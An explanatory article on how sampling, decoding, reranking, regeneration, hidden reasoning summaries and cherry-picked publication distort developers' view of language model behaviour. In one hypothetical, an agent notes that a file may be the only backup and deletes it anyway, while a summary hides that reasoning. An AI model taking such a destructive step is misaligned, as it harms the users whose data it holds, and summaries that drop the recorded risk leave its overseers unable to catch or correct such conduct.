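# Selective display of model outputs and developers' perception of model behaviour

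## Why one output says little about a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. It builds each answer by drawing pieces of text at random, some of them far more probable than others, so it may well answer the same question differently the second time. The people who build and test models read very few of the possible answers, and those few are seldom a random sample. For example, an alert may flag an alarming answer, or a colleague may forward a funny one. Selective display is this narrowing from everything a model could produce to what somebody reads. It can give developers a wrong picture of a model's behaviour even when every output they read is genuine.

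"Developers" has a wide sense here: the researchers who study models, the evaluators who test them and the engineers who build products on them.

### How a model draws its text

A model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) warns against the popular description of this as predicting the "next best word", because the model's computation ends in a full set of probabilities and choosing a word is a further step. Aboulalaâ compares that step to throwing a dart at a line with one segment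 per token, where each segment's length is proportional to the token's probability. The dart lands on the longest segment more often than on any other, but it often lands elsewhere.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example in which a customer-support agent (a program in which a model chooses actions as well as words) has received a message about a refund. The next token can be one of four, each standing for an action. The actions and their scores are look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all four tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is raised.

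| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. The gap of 1.15 between looking up the order and escalating makes the lookup about three times as probable at temperature 1, ten times at 0.5 and less than twice at 2. Many decoders also drop the least probable tokens before sampling, keeping only the k most probable (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p).

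Each token changes the text on which the next computation runs, so small differences grow. Depending on one draw, the support agent may query the order database or transfer the customer to a human, and after that the two runs have little in common. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The output distribution for an input is the set of all outputs the model could give, each with its probability. A sample is one output drawn from that distribution.

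A sample generally does not come close to the most probable output, which might be thought of as the model's "real" answer. Aboulalaâ uses a biased coin to explain why. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Typical sequences contain some tails. The same is true of long texts, and the most probable text, when a program searches for it, is often short, bland or repetitive.

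A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even with the temperature set to zero. The sampling formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software usually takes the top-scoring token every time, a method known as greedy decoding. This gives the same output on every run on a fully controlled machine, but it may not on a commercial service. Hydari and Iqbal cite He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who explain that the server processes requests from several users in one batch, and that the make-up of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding errors. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it can differ. Even a repeatable output would be only one of the many that users could get when the product samples.

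Some models no longer support the setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-k and top-p. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives the same notice for that model. Developers cannot turn off the variation in these models' outputs or increase it to see more of the range, but they can still send the same input many times.

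### Patterns that no single output contains

A single output shows little of how a model behaves, even when nobody has selected it. For example, when given the prompt "write a story", Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote about Elias, who has kept a lighthouse for forty years and climbs 212 steps every night to tend a captured nebula in place of a lamp. Read alone, the story is slightly ornate, with one or two inventive touches.

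For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending five short requests, a thousand times each, to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, the name Elias in 26.5% and the name Elara in 13.1%. At least one of eleven words, including those three, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. In a comparison set of 2,700 contemporary English-language novels, Elias was about 900 times rarer and Elara's rate rounded to zero per million words.

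Elara had already become something of a joke among heavy users of these systems. The journalist Max Read found nobody named "Elara Voss" in American public records and no character by that name in any book published before 2023. When he wrote, Amazon listed 62 books by authors with that name. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model for short biographies of an invented historical figure, and most of the figures in the set they display are named Elara.

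A reader of one story has no reason to notice a character named Elara, because every invented character needs a name and Elara is a plausible one. Reading a few more stories may not help much. At Hamilton and Mimno's overall rate of 13.1%, a person who reads ten stories has only about a 38% chance of meeting an Elara at least twice. Their sample of 20,000 stories leaves little doubt that the name recurs, but the rate is an average over four fairly small models and five bare requests. Names also varied more between models than any other feature did, so the rate should not be assumed to hold for language models in general.

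A model's answers can also vary much less than their wording. Reif and colleagues gave a model the request "name a Greek god or goddess" at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The answer was consistently Zeus, and only the phrasing around it varied. "Zeus" is correct, so someone checking outputs one at a time would not mark it wrong. The temperature formula probably explains why the setting made so little difference. If one token's score is far enough ahead of the rest, that token keeps nearly all the probability whether the scores are divided by 0.1 or 0.9. A developer who saw the wording change from run to run could easily mistake that for variety in the answers.

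The same problem appears with random numbers, where the correct distribution is known. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, prompted ChatGPT-4 and Codex, two OpenAI systems, for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They collected 510 from one and 200 from the other, and neither set was close to even. Any single number in that range is a valid output, so the error is visible only in the proportions across many outputs.

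In the same paper, Renda and colleagues tested two ways of getting numbers from smaller open models. They either drew each number separately from a fixed input or had the model write a list, where it saw the earlier numbers before producing the next. The separate draws generally came closer to the intended even spread, though the researchers acknowledge that better settings might have helped the lists. A single request for "ten story ideas" therefore yields one sample of ten ideas that influence each other, and getting ten samples takes ten separate requests.

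### What developers look at

A chat window shows one output at a time. A notebook, a document where many researchers write code and see its results, might hold a handful. A score table reduces hundreds of runs to a few averages and usually omits the text. A log viewer opens the stored record of a model's inputs, outputs and actions, but a person reads that record one transcript (a complete run or conversation) at a time.

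Reif and colleagues interviewed thirteen researchers, ten of them doctoral students, about how they examine model outputs. By default they read outputs directly, generally in notebooks or plain text files, and they often sampled five to ten to get a feel for a model. They knew that one output could mislead. One researcher, who did not yet have programmatic access to ChatGPT, recruited her husband and a graduate student to enter prompts by hand hundreds of times to look for unusual behaviour. Another had tried an automatic metric and, since it seemed fine, "didn't look too closely". Most found long lists of raw text overwhelming. The interviewees had hands-on experience of judging model outputs and were recruited through personal contacts, and there is little reason to expect that engineers working to a product deadline read more than they did.

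### The arithmetic of selection

So far the outputs have been fair draws. Now add a display rule, which is whatever decides which outputs a person gets to see: a ranking, a filter, an alert, a colleague's choice. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a share p of a model's outputs, and that an output with the behaviour is r times as likely to reach the developer as an output without it. Among the outputs the developer sees, the behaviour's expected share is

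pr / (pr + 1 − p)

An example with 1,000 outputs shows how the formula works. Suppose a behaviour has a true share of 2%, so 20 outputs have it and 980 do not. If an alert system passes on all 20 and one in ten of the others, r is 10. The developer sees 20 + 98 = 118 outputs, and 17% of them have the behaviour. If a filter instead removes nine in ten of the outputs with the behaviour and passes on all the others, r is 0.1. The developer then sees 2 + 980 = 982 outputs, and 0.2% of them have the behaviour. Two people can therefore study the same model on the same input, read only real outputs, and reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 80.

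| True share p | r = 1/10 | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 20% | 71% | 96% |

The odds of a behaviour among the outputs a developer sees are its true odds times r. So for a rare behaviour, the visible share is roughly r times the true share, until the visible share gets large enough to level off towards 100%.

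A display rule can favour a behaviour without being designed to. The ratio r is the average chance of display for outputs with the behaviour, divided by the average chance for the rest. If a viewer puts the longest transcripts at the top, and runs in which the model gets confused tend to be long, then r for confusion is above 1.

Developers need r to work out the true share from the visible share, and they often do not know it. A visible share of 17% fits a true share of 2% if r is 10, 17% if r is 1, and about 67% if r is one tenth. Reading a hundred more outputs that arrive by the same route would make the 17% estimate steadier, but the true share could still be different.

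### "It can" and "it usually does"

Picking out an output is not wrong in itself, but it can do harm, depending on the claim the output is used to support.

An existence claim is a claim that a model can do something, such as prove a particular theorem or disclose a customer's address. One genuine output is enough to establish it, whether the developer found that output on the first attempt or the thousandth. An output is genuine if the input, model and settings were the ones stated and nobody edited the text. Its interest also depends on how easily luck could have produced it. Aboulalaâ points out that every token keeps some probability when the decoder cuts nothing off, so in the weakest sense a model "can" produce almost any text. A right answer to a four-option question proves little, since a blind guess succeeds one time in four. A correct proof several pages long is stronger evidence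 because luck is very unlikely to produce one. A leaked address matters even if it happens only once, because a single leak is enough to do the damage.

A claim that a model usually, rarely or never does something requires knowing how the displayed outputs were chosen. It also requires enough samples, and rarer behaviours require more.

In the toy support agent example, a claim that a behaviour can occur turns into a claim that it is common. At temperature 1, the agent denies the refund request in 1.9% of runs. An engineer tries the same message fifty times, which gives a 62% chance of at least one denial, gets one, and posts a screenshot of it to the team. The screenshot establishes that the agent can deny this refund, which is useful to know because someone may want to block that action. But the team is soon discussing the agent as one that turns customers away, and their only evidence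 is a single output selected because it was a denial. When only denials are shown, they make up 100% of the outputs the team sees, whatever their true share, as long as it isn't zero.

An engineer can just as easily conclude, wrongly, that a model never does something. A second engineer who tries the message ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no denial. She sees none and reports that the agent never does it. Reif and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues in which people writing prompts made both errors. Some stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted had appeared once, and others gave up a promising prompt after one failure. One genuine counterexample, such as the screenshot, is enough to disprove the second engineer's claim, but no single output could have proved it.

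## Where outputs are filtered before a developer sees them

The engineer who posted the screenshot knew it was a selection, but a developer may not know about the many selections software makes before anyone reads the output. The first happens in the decoder, the routine that turns a model's probabilities into text.

### Decoding

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the toy support agent looks up the order on every run. At temperature 1 it does that in only 63.7% of runs and escalates the case to a human in another 20.2%. A developer who tests with greedy decoding never sees an escalation. Low temperatures have a similar but weaker effect. At 0.5 the agent denies the refund in about one run in a thousand, compared with one in fifty at temperature 1. If the product samples at temperature 1, tests at these settings understate how much the agent's behaviour varies.

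Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable output, because it picks the most probable next token at each step without accounting for the tokens that could follow. Suppose a model begins an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it has ten equally probable ways to continue, and after "No" it has only one. The most probable complete answer is the "No" answer, at 40%, but greedy decoding returns one of the "Yes" answers, which have a probability of 6% each.

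Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that testing with one repeatable output per prompt can miss an ability, since a correct answer with a probability of 30% may never be the top choice, and can also miss dangerous answers that appear only in repeated sampling. They report both effects from their experiments. But their safety comparison varies the prompts as well as drawing many samples. A reworded prompt has its own output distribution, so greedy decoding on that prompt might have shown the same failure. They also grant that exactly repeatable output is very useful for debugging.

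Runs at temperature zero can still differ because of rounding errors, which depend on the order in which numbers are added. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The batch size varies with the load on the server, so a developer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many people attribute the differences to a processor's parallel threads, which finish in an unpredictable order and so add up the same numbers differently each time. That account is only partly right, because a typical pass through a language model usually contains no additions that depend on which thread finishes first, according to Thinking Machines Lab, quoted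 by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model continuing a recipe after "sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%. A rounding difference can reverse their order and lead to a different recipe. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-editing software, 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs. Software that did its calculations the same way for every batch size made all the runs match, with about 34% overhead. Joshi and colleagues also cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test suite varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

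This leftover variation is a poor guide to the output distribution. Rounding errors can swap two tokens that are almost tied, but they cannot lift a token with a probability of 20% above one with 64%. A developer who runs the support agent ten times at temperature zero may notice small differences in wording and think she has seen the full range of its responses, even though she has not seen an escalation.

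With some models, developers cannot choose greedy decoding or read token probabilities. Microsoft's documentation lists temperature, top-p and token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Asking a model how confident it is does not reliably replace the missing probabilities. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the percentage a model writes down may not match the probability it gave to the answer.

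### Best-of-n and reranking

A system can also generate several complete outputs and show only one. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n outputs, scores them and shows the user the one with the highest score. The scores may come from software tests, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or the first model's own probabilities. Engineers call sorting the outputs by score "reranking".

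Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts. The probability that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. If the scorer always recognises a correct solution, a developer who sees only the output it chooses from each ten will think the model succeeds about 65% of the time.

Two measures keep these cases apart. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, then

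pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and

pass^k = p^k

is the chance that all k succeed.

| Success rate p | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 77% |

A model that succeeds 80% of the time can look almost perfect or quite unreliable, depending on how its outputs are counted. Over five independent attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 33% chance of succeeding every time. The first figure is relevant to a programmer who can test five patches and keep one that works, and the second to a company whose support agent must handle five customers correctly in a row.

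Reranking removes failures as effectively as it finds successes. If 20% of a model's outputs are rude and the scorer always ranks polite outputs above rude ones, a best-of-five system shows a rude output only when all five candidates are rude, which happens about three times in 10,000. In terms of the earlier ratio r, reranking cuts the odds of a rude output appearing to about 1/780 of their true value.

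A scorer that favors a certain kind of error has the opposite effect. Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are confidently wrong and that the scorer always ranks them first because they sound confident. A system that generates five outputs and shows only the top-ranked one will then show a confident error 41% of the time, and a developer who sees only those selected outputs will think the model is far worse than it is.

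In self-consistency decoding, which Joshi and colleagues describe, a system samples several chains of reasoning and combines their answers, typically by returning the most common one. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time, a vote among five samples returns that answer 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 returns it about 98% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the developer sees less of the variation in the model's answers.

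Outputs can be filtered without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI's older text-completion service had a "best of" setting that generated several outputs on the server and returned only the one with the highest probability under the model. With the setting at ten, someone who posted the first reply they received was still posting one selected from ten outputs.

### The chat window and the regenerate button

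Software other than the model may have shaped the one reply that a chat window shows. Michaelov and colleagues list what a commercial product can add to a model, including a hidden system prompt (instructions the company adds before the user's text), web search, customisation for each user and filters that block undesirable output. Two developers who type the same sentence may therefore be sampling from different output distributions. If neither ever sees an insult, they cannot tell whether the model never writes insults or a filter removes them.

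The company can also change a model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which performance at recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between versions. A developer's impression of a chatbot from a few months earlier may therefore be based on a different model.

The regenerate button draws a new reply to the same message. People are likely to press it when they dislike a reply and stop when they get one they like. When they do, the reply left on the screen is a good one whatever the model's success rate. Someone who pressed the button ten times and read every reply would have a small but fair sample.

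Stopping at the first success can also distort a rate that a developer works out from several sessions. Suppose that a reply is good with probability p = 10%, and that on many different days a developer regenerates until she gets a good one. About 10% of all the replies she has drawn are good. If she instead takes each day's share of good replies, such as one in one, one in four or one in twenty, and averages the shares, she will expect to get

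−p ln p / (1 − p)

which is about 26%. A day on which the first reply was good counts as a 100% success rate, and those days pull up the average. A tester who regenerates until the model misbehaves will overestimate misbehaviour in the same way.

### Reasoning that the provider hides or summarises

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called thinking or chain of thought, before they answer. This text may show why a model chose an action, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not return it in full from their current hosted models.

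According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no display setting returns the raw reasoning. One setting returns a summary written by a different model, and another returns an empty field, which is the default on recent models. A third, still in beta, returns only the short progress updates that some models write between uses of a tool, such as a search engine or a code editor. Asking for the reasoning in the prompt is not reliable either, because on several models the request may end in a refusal.

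OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers GPT-5.5, says that developers can't see the raw reasoning and must opt in to get a summary. They receive a count of the hidden tokens. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so a developer without the summary reads 14% of what the model wrote.

Developers who opt in to reasoning summaries do not always receive them. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a poster reporting the company's internal position writes that o3, an earlier reasoning model, sometimes leaves out a requested summary, particularly when the request includes tools. An agent with tools can delete files or send messages, so the summary may be missing when a developer most needs it.

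Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking to developers, but the later Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In *Extended thinking*, AWS told customers who wanted the full text from Claude 4 models to contact their account team. Developers can still get raw reasoning from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, can pass the raw text on to developers.

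| Model | Reasoning returned by default | Most that a setting returns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | Summary |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (with thinking turned on) | Summary | Summary |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with thinking turned on) | Full text | Full text |
| GPT-5.5 | None, only a token count | Summary |
| gpt-oss | Full text, if the host passes it on | Full text |

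Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking while preventing misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries. Anthropic also says that returning an empty thinking field lets the final answer start arriving sooner, though the customer still pays for the hidden tokens.

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but developers cannot check this without the raw text. Suppose an agent writes "this may be the only backup" in its raw reasoning, then deletes the file. A summary might mention only the removal of unneeded files. The developer would then treat the deletion as an oversight, even though the model had written down the risk and gone ahead. Raw reasoning may also be an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer, but in this case it would have included the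 sentence about the backup.

Summaries can also contain material that a developer cannot trace to the model's raw reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and answers with one plain sentence naming Paris. According to the summary, the model considered adding "just a hint of that charm" to its reply.

Counting is unreliable for the same reason. If a developer searches 1,000 summaries for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, the count depends on both how often the model wrote such remarks and how often the summarising model kept them. Amazon warns that the summarising model's prompt may change, so the count could rise or fall even if the model under study stayed the same.

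### Score tables

A benchmark tests a model on a set of tasks, often hundreds, and a score table gives the share it passed. Each run may be thousands of words long, but the table reduces it to pass or fail. A lucky guess counts as much as a careful solution, and a refusal, a near miss and a software crash all count as failures. The table can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what the grader overlooked.

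According to OpenAI's guide, if a model reaches its token limit while it is still reasoning, the response is marked "incomplete" and may contain no visible text. A grader that looks only for the right answer records this as a fail, and the developer may conclude that the model cannot do the task. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

An average also doesn't show how failures are spread over the tasks. Suppose two agents each average 80% on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80 and fails the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each task. If both repeat the test five times, the first agent passes 80 tasks on all five runs. The second passes only about 33 on all five, but it solves nearly every task at least once. A table from a single run would give both agents about the same score, so a developer couldn't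 tell from it whether to look for a missing skill, as in the first agent, or a reliability problem, as in the second.

Greedy decoding makes such a table even cruder. If three successive models give the right answer to a question a probability of 10%, 30% and 45%, but each gives one wrong answer a higher probability, all three score zero, although the third would be right almost half the time if its answers were sampled. Joshi and colleagues report a similar effect for abilities that appear as models grow larger. The improvement was clear under repeated sampling but effectively absent from greedy scores.

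### Examples in papers, launches and posts

People also select outputs for publication. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) and labelled each sample with the number of tries it took. The best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, was labelled "10 tries".

The announcement had eight such samples. Three came from the first try and one from the second. The other four took 5, 10, 25 and 25 tries. The two that took 25 were a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling. Readers saw eight of the 70 outputs. OpenAI also wrote that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit and did poorly on technical ones.

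The labels could not show how OpenAI had picked the prompts. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had hand-chosen the samples and was "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though it thought them "not too unrepresentative". A first-try label rules out picking among outputs for one prompt, but a writer could still try twenty prompts once each and publish only the three that went well.

Publishing uncurated samples next to the chosen ones lets readers judge for themselves. In a thread titled *Better language models and their implications* on the discussion site Tildes, a commenter pointed to 500 random GPT-2 samples that OpenAI had released, and found some of them clearly weaker than those in the announcement but still "extremely impressive". In May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and decoding setting, enough for researchers to count repetitions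 and other faults themselves.

Readers also need to know how the prompts were chosen, as a dispute over PaLM, a Google model from 2022, shows. Google published examples in which PaLM explained jokes. Each prompt began with two worked examples, followed by the joke to explain. In *Are PaLM outputs cherry-picked?*, a forum user examined the PaLM paper's description of the method. The researchers had written the worked examples before seeing any results, and they used greedy decoding, so they could not have drawn many answers to one joke and kept the best. But the user could not tell whether the researchers had also chosen the jokes before seeing any results. If not, the published outputs "could be strongly selected with the selection magnitude unreported".

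The user's reading is sound, and it applies to any paper that relies on greedy decoding as a safeguard. If a model explains 30% of jokes well, a researcher who tries thirty jokes will have about nine good explanations to print, even though the model gave only one output per joke. Nothing in the post shows that Google's researchers did this. Journalists then made their own selection from what Google had published. Vice's *Google Is Teaching AI to Explain Your Jokes to You* singled out the "most surprising" examples, including PaLM's identification of a question about a zebra and an umbrella as an anti-joke.

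On social media, selection happens even if nobody tries more than once. If 10,000 people each send a model one message, and one reply in a thousand is astonishing, about ten people will get an astonishing reply, and each can truthfully post it as a "first try". The others have little reason to post, so a developer who follows the topic sees about ten astonishing replies and no record of the rest.

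To judge how typical an example is, readers need to know how many prompts were tried, how many outputs were drawn for each and how the example was chosen, as well as which model produced it. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers who use closed models to report at least the approximate version and the date, which helps readers recognise when a result may no longer apply. An example meant only to show that something is possible does not need the counts or the selection rule, and Michaelov and colleagues accept even a closed model for that purpose.

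Selected outputs are sometimes the right thing to study. If a product generates five candidates and sends the user only the top-rated one, a developer who wants to know what users experience should read the top-rated outputs. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could in principle evaluate closed systems as complete commercial products, if the version stayed fixed. The results would describe the product, but researchers could not use them to explain why it behaves as it does.

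This defence holds only if the test uses the same selection as the product, with the same number of candidates and the same scorer. Someone who reads fifty reranked replies and forwards the best has added a selection step that the product lacks. The defence also fails when discarded candidates have effects. An agent that makes five attempts on a live database may leave five sets of changes, even if the developer reads about only one.

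The GPT-2 samples, each the best of 25, were better evidence of how the model could be misused than of how it usually writes. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news and spam, and its May 2019 update listed the role of humans in generating text among the factors in its release decisions. A propagandist can generate 25 texts and keep the best, so the best of 25 fairly represents what a propagandist could publish. A company that wants to send out the model's text unread might get a text that good about one time in 25.

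## What people conclude from the outputs they see

A developer who has read a few outputs has to guess what else the model could have produced for the same inputs, since its sampling is random, and what it would produce for inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have studied both kinds of guess, but mostly with students and paid online workers, and with models that are now several years old.

### Stopping after one success or one failure

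In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people with no training in AI build a chatbot by writing instructions for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The participants had a tool for testing prompts systematically, but they mostly improvised. They changed the instructions, tried the chatbot and judged the change by its replies. The two errors described earlier, stopping as soon as a prompt had worked once and dropping it after one failure, come from this study.

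A developer who tries two prompts once each learns little about which is better. Suppose the old prompt gives a good reply 60% of the time and the new one 80%. There is a 56% chance that both succeed or both fail, in which case she learns nothing about which is better. There is a 32% chance that only the new prompt succeeds and a 12% chance that only the old one does, so when the results differ, they favor the worse prompt more than a quarter of the time.

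The participants also brought expectations from giving instructions to other people, which may explain why one try seemed enough to them. A person who follows an instruction correctly has usually understood it and will follow it again, but a model that samples its replies may fail the next time it gets the same instruction.

The study shows that these errors happen, but ten people are too few to estimate how common they are. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people who saw five replies to each prompt would have chosen better prompts.

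### From one question to another

People also generalise from one input to a different one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind these guesses the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

which is a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen its answer to another question x′. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may well expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but may draw no conclusion about Japanese literature.

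These beliefs matter because people use them to decide what to give a model to do. On an ordinary benchmark, the questions are fixed in advance, so a model that can answer more of them scores higher. But when people choose the questions, a stronger model can end up with a worse record. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic gives it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. She concludes that the stronger model is good at mathematics in general. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

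To measure how people generalise, the researchers ran a survey on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey never named the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, literature, arithmetic and logic puzzles.

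In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers did not change anyone's mind about the other question. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and chose more of those pairs in each new stage of the survey. The resulting dataset of 18,972 judgements is a selected sample. In the final test set of 492 pairs, 43% produced a change of belief, but the researchers had aimed for about half, so the figure does not measure how often one answer changes a person's mind in ordinary use.

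The changes in people's beliefs were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions where beliefs changed and one where they did not, BERT ranked the first as more likely to change beliefs about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that knew only whether the model's first answer was correct. BERT gave wrong answers an average probability of 46% of changing people's beliefs, compared with 32% for right answers. For example, a correct answer to an easy question about colour hardly affected the predicted belief about a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer did. A developer who sees one failure may therefore change her view of a model more than after one success.

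People can generalise wrongly even between questions that look almost the same. Meta's Llama-2 70B worked out which position one player held after a series of swaps in a football team. Participants who saw a correct answer to that question became more confident that the model would answer a nearly identical one correctly, but it got that one wrong. The model also answered a question about Hume's theory of morality correctly, but failed to identify which of two short scenarios described a clear moral wrong.

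Vafa and colleagues then asked how well people's beliefs would match eight real models. Their score gives credit for confidence in a question the model gets right and for doubt about a question it gets wrong. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's belief, the score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α sets how much wrong answers count. If a person uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), their threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers averaged the score over pairs of questions and rescaled it to between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

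| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The reversal in their figures is small, though, and GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on the questions a model got wrong, so the score is close to the average doubt about those questions. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that the estimated belief in its wrong answers averaged a little over 60%. The average for Alpaca, a far weaker model, was only slightly lower. The poor match between people's beliefs and every model's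 mistakes is perhaps more striking than the reversal.

The beliefs in this last step are also BERT's predictions, averaged over 500 randomly chosen pairs of questions. Nobody in the study used GPT-4 and decided what to give it. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can do worse on the questions people choose for it, and the survey shows that people's generalisations have a pattern. It is still unclear how often real users run into the problem, particularly since a developer would normally see more than one answer before deciding.

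### Two, three or ten answers at once

Showing people several answers might help if a single answer can mislead them. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One vs. Many* with 252 people, also recruited on Prolific. Each participant read one, two or three passages, supposedly from an AI assistant called Infomigo, about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. The researchers edited one ChatGPT passage of each kind and then produced paraphrases, so that they could control whether the passages agreed. Participants answered three questions about the text and rated the assistant's capacity on a seven-point scale.

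People who read passages that disagreed gave the assistant lower ratings. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, Lee and colleagues estimated the drop at 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), which is small compared with how widely people's ratings varied. The drop appeared whether people read two passages or three.

The result for comprehension is less certain. Average scores were similar whether people read consistent or inconsistent passages. The researchers found a benefit from inconsistency, of 0.13 standard deviations, only after they adjusted for factors such as how many passages were correct and which came first. The benefit was significant with two passages but not with three. Some participants who read three passages said they had gone with the majority. Lee and colleagues also suggest that three passages were more than people wanted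 to read carefully.

The effect on people's answers was easier to see. Participants guessed the country before reading anything. Among those whose guess differed from the assistant's answer, 54 of 57 adopted its answer when all the passages they read agreed, including those who read only one. When one of three passages contradicted the other two, 38 of 54 adopted the majority answer. Of the 19 people who had guessed correctly and then read only wrong passages, 18 ended up with the wrong answer. Some of them may have thought they were supposed to report what the text said, since it was a reading comprehension task. Even so, people were noticeably less likely to adopt the majority answer when one passage contradicted it.

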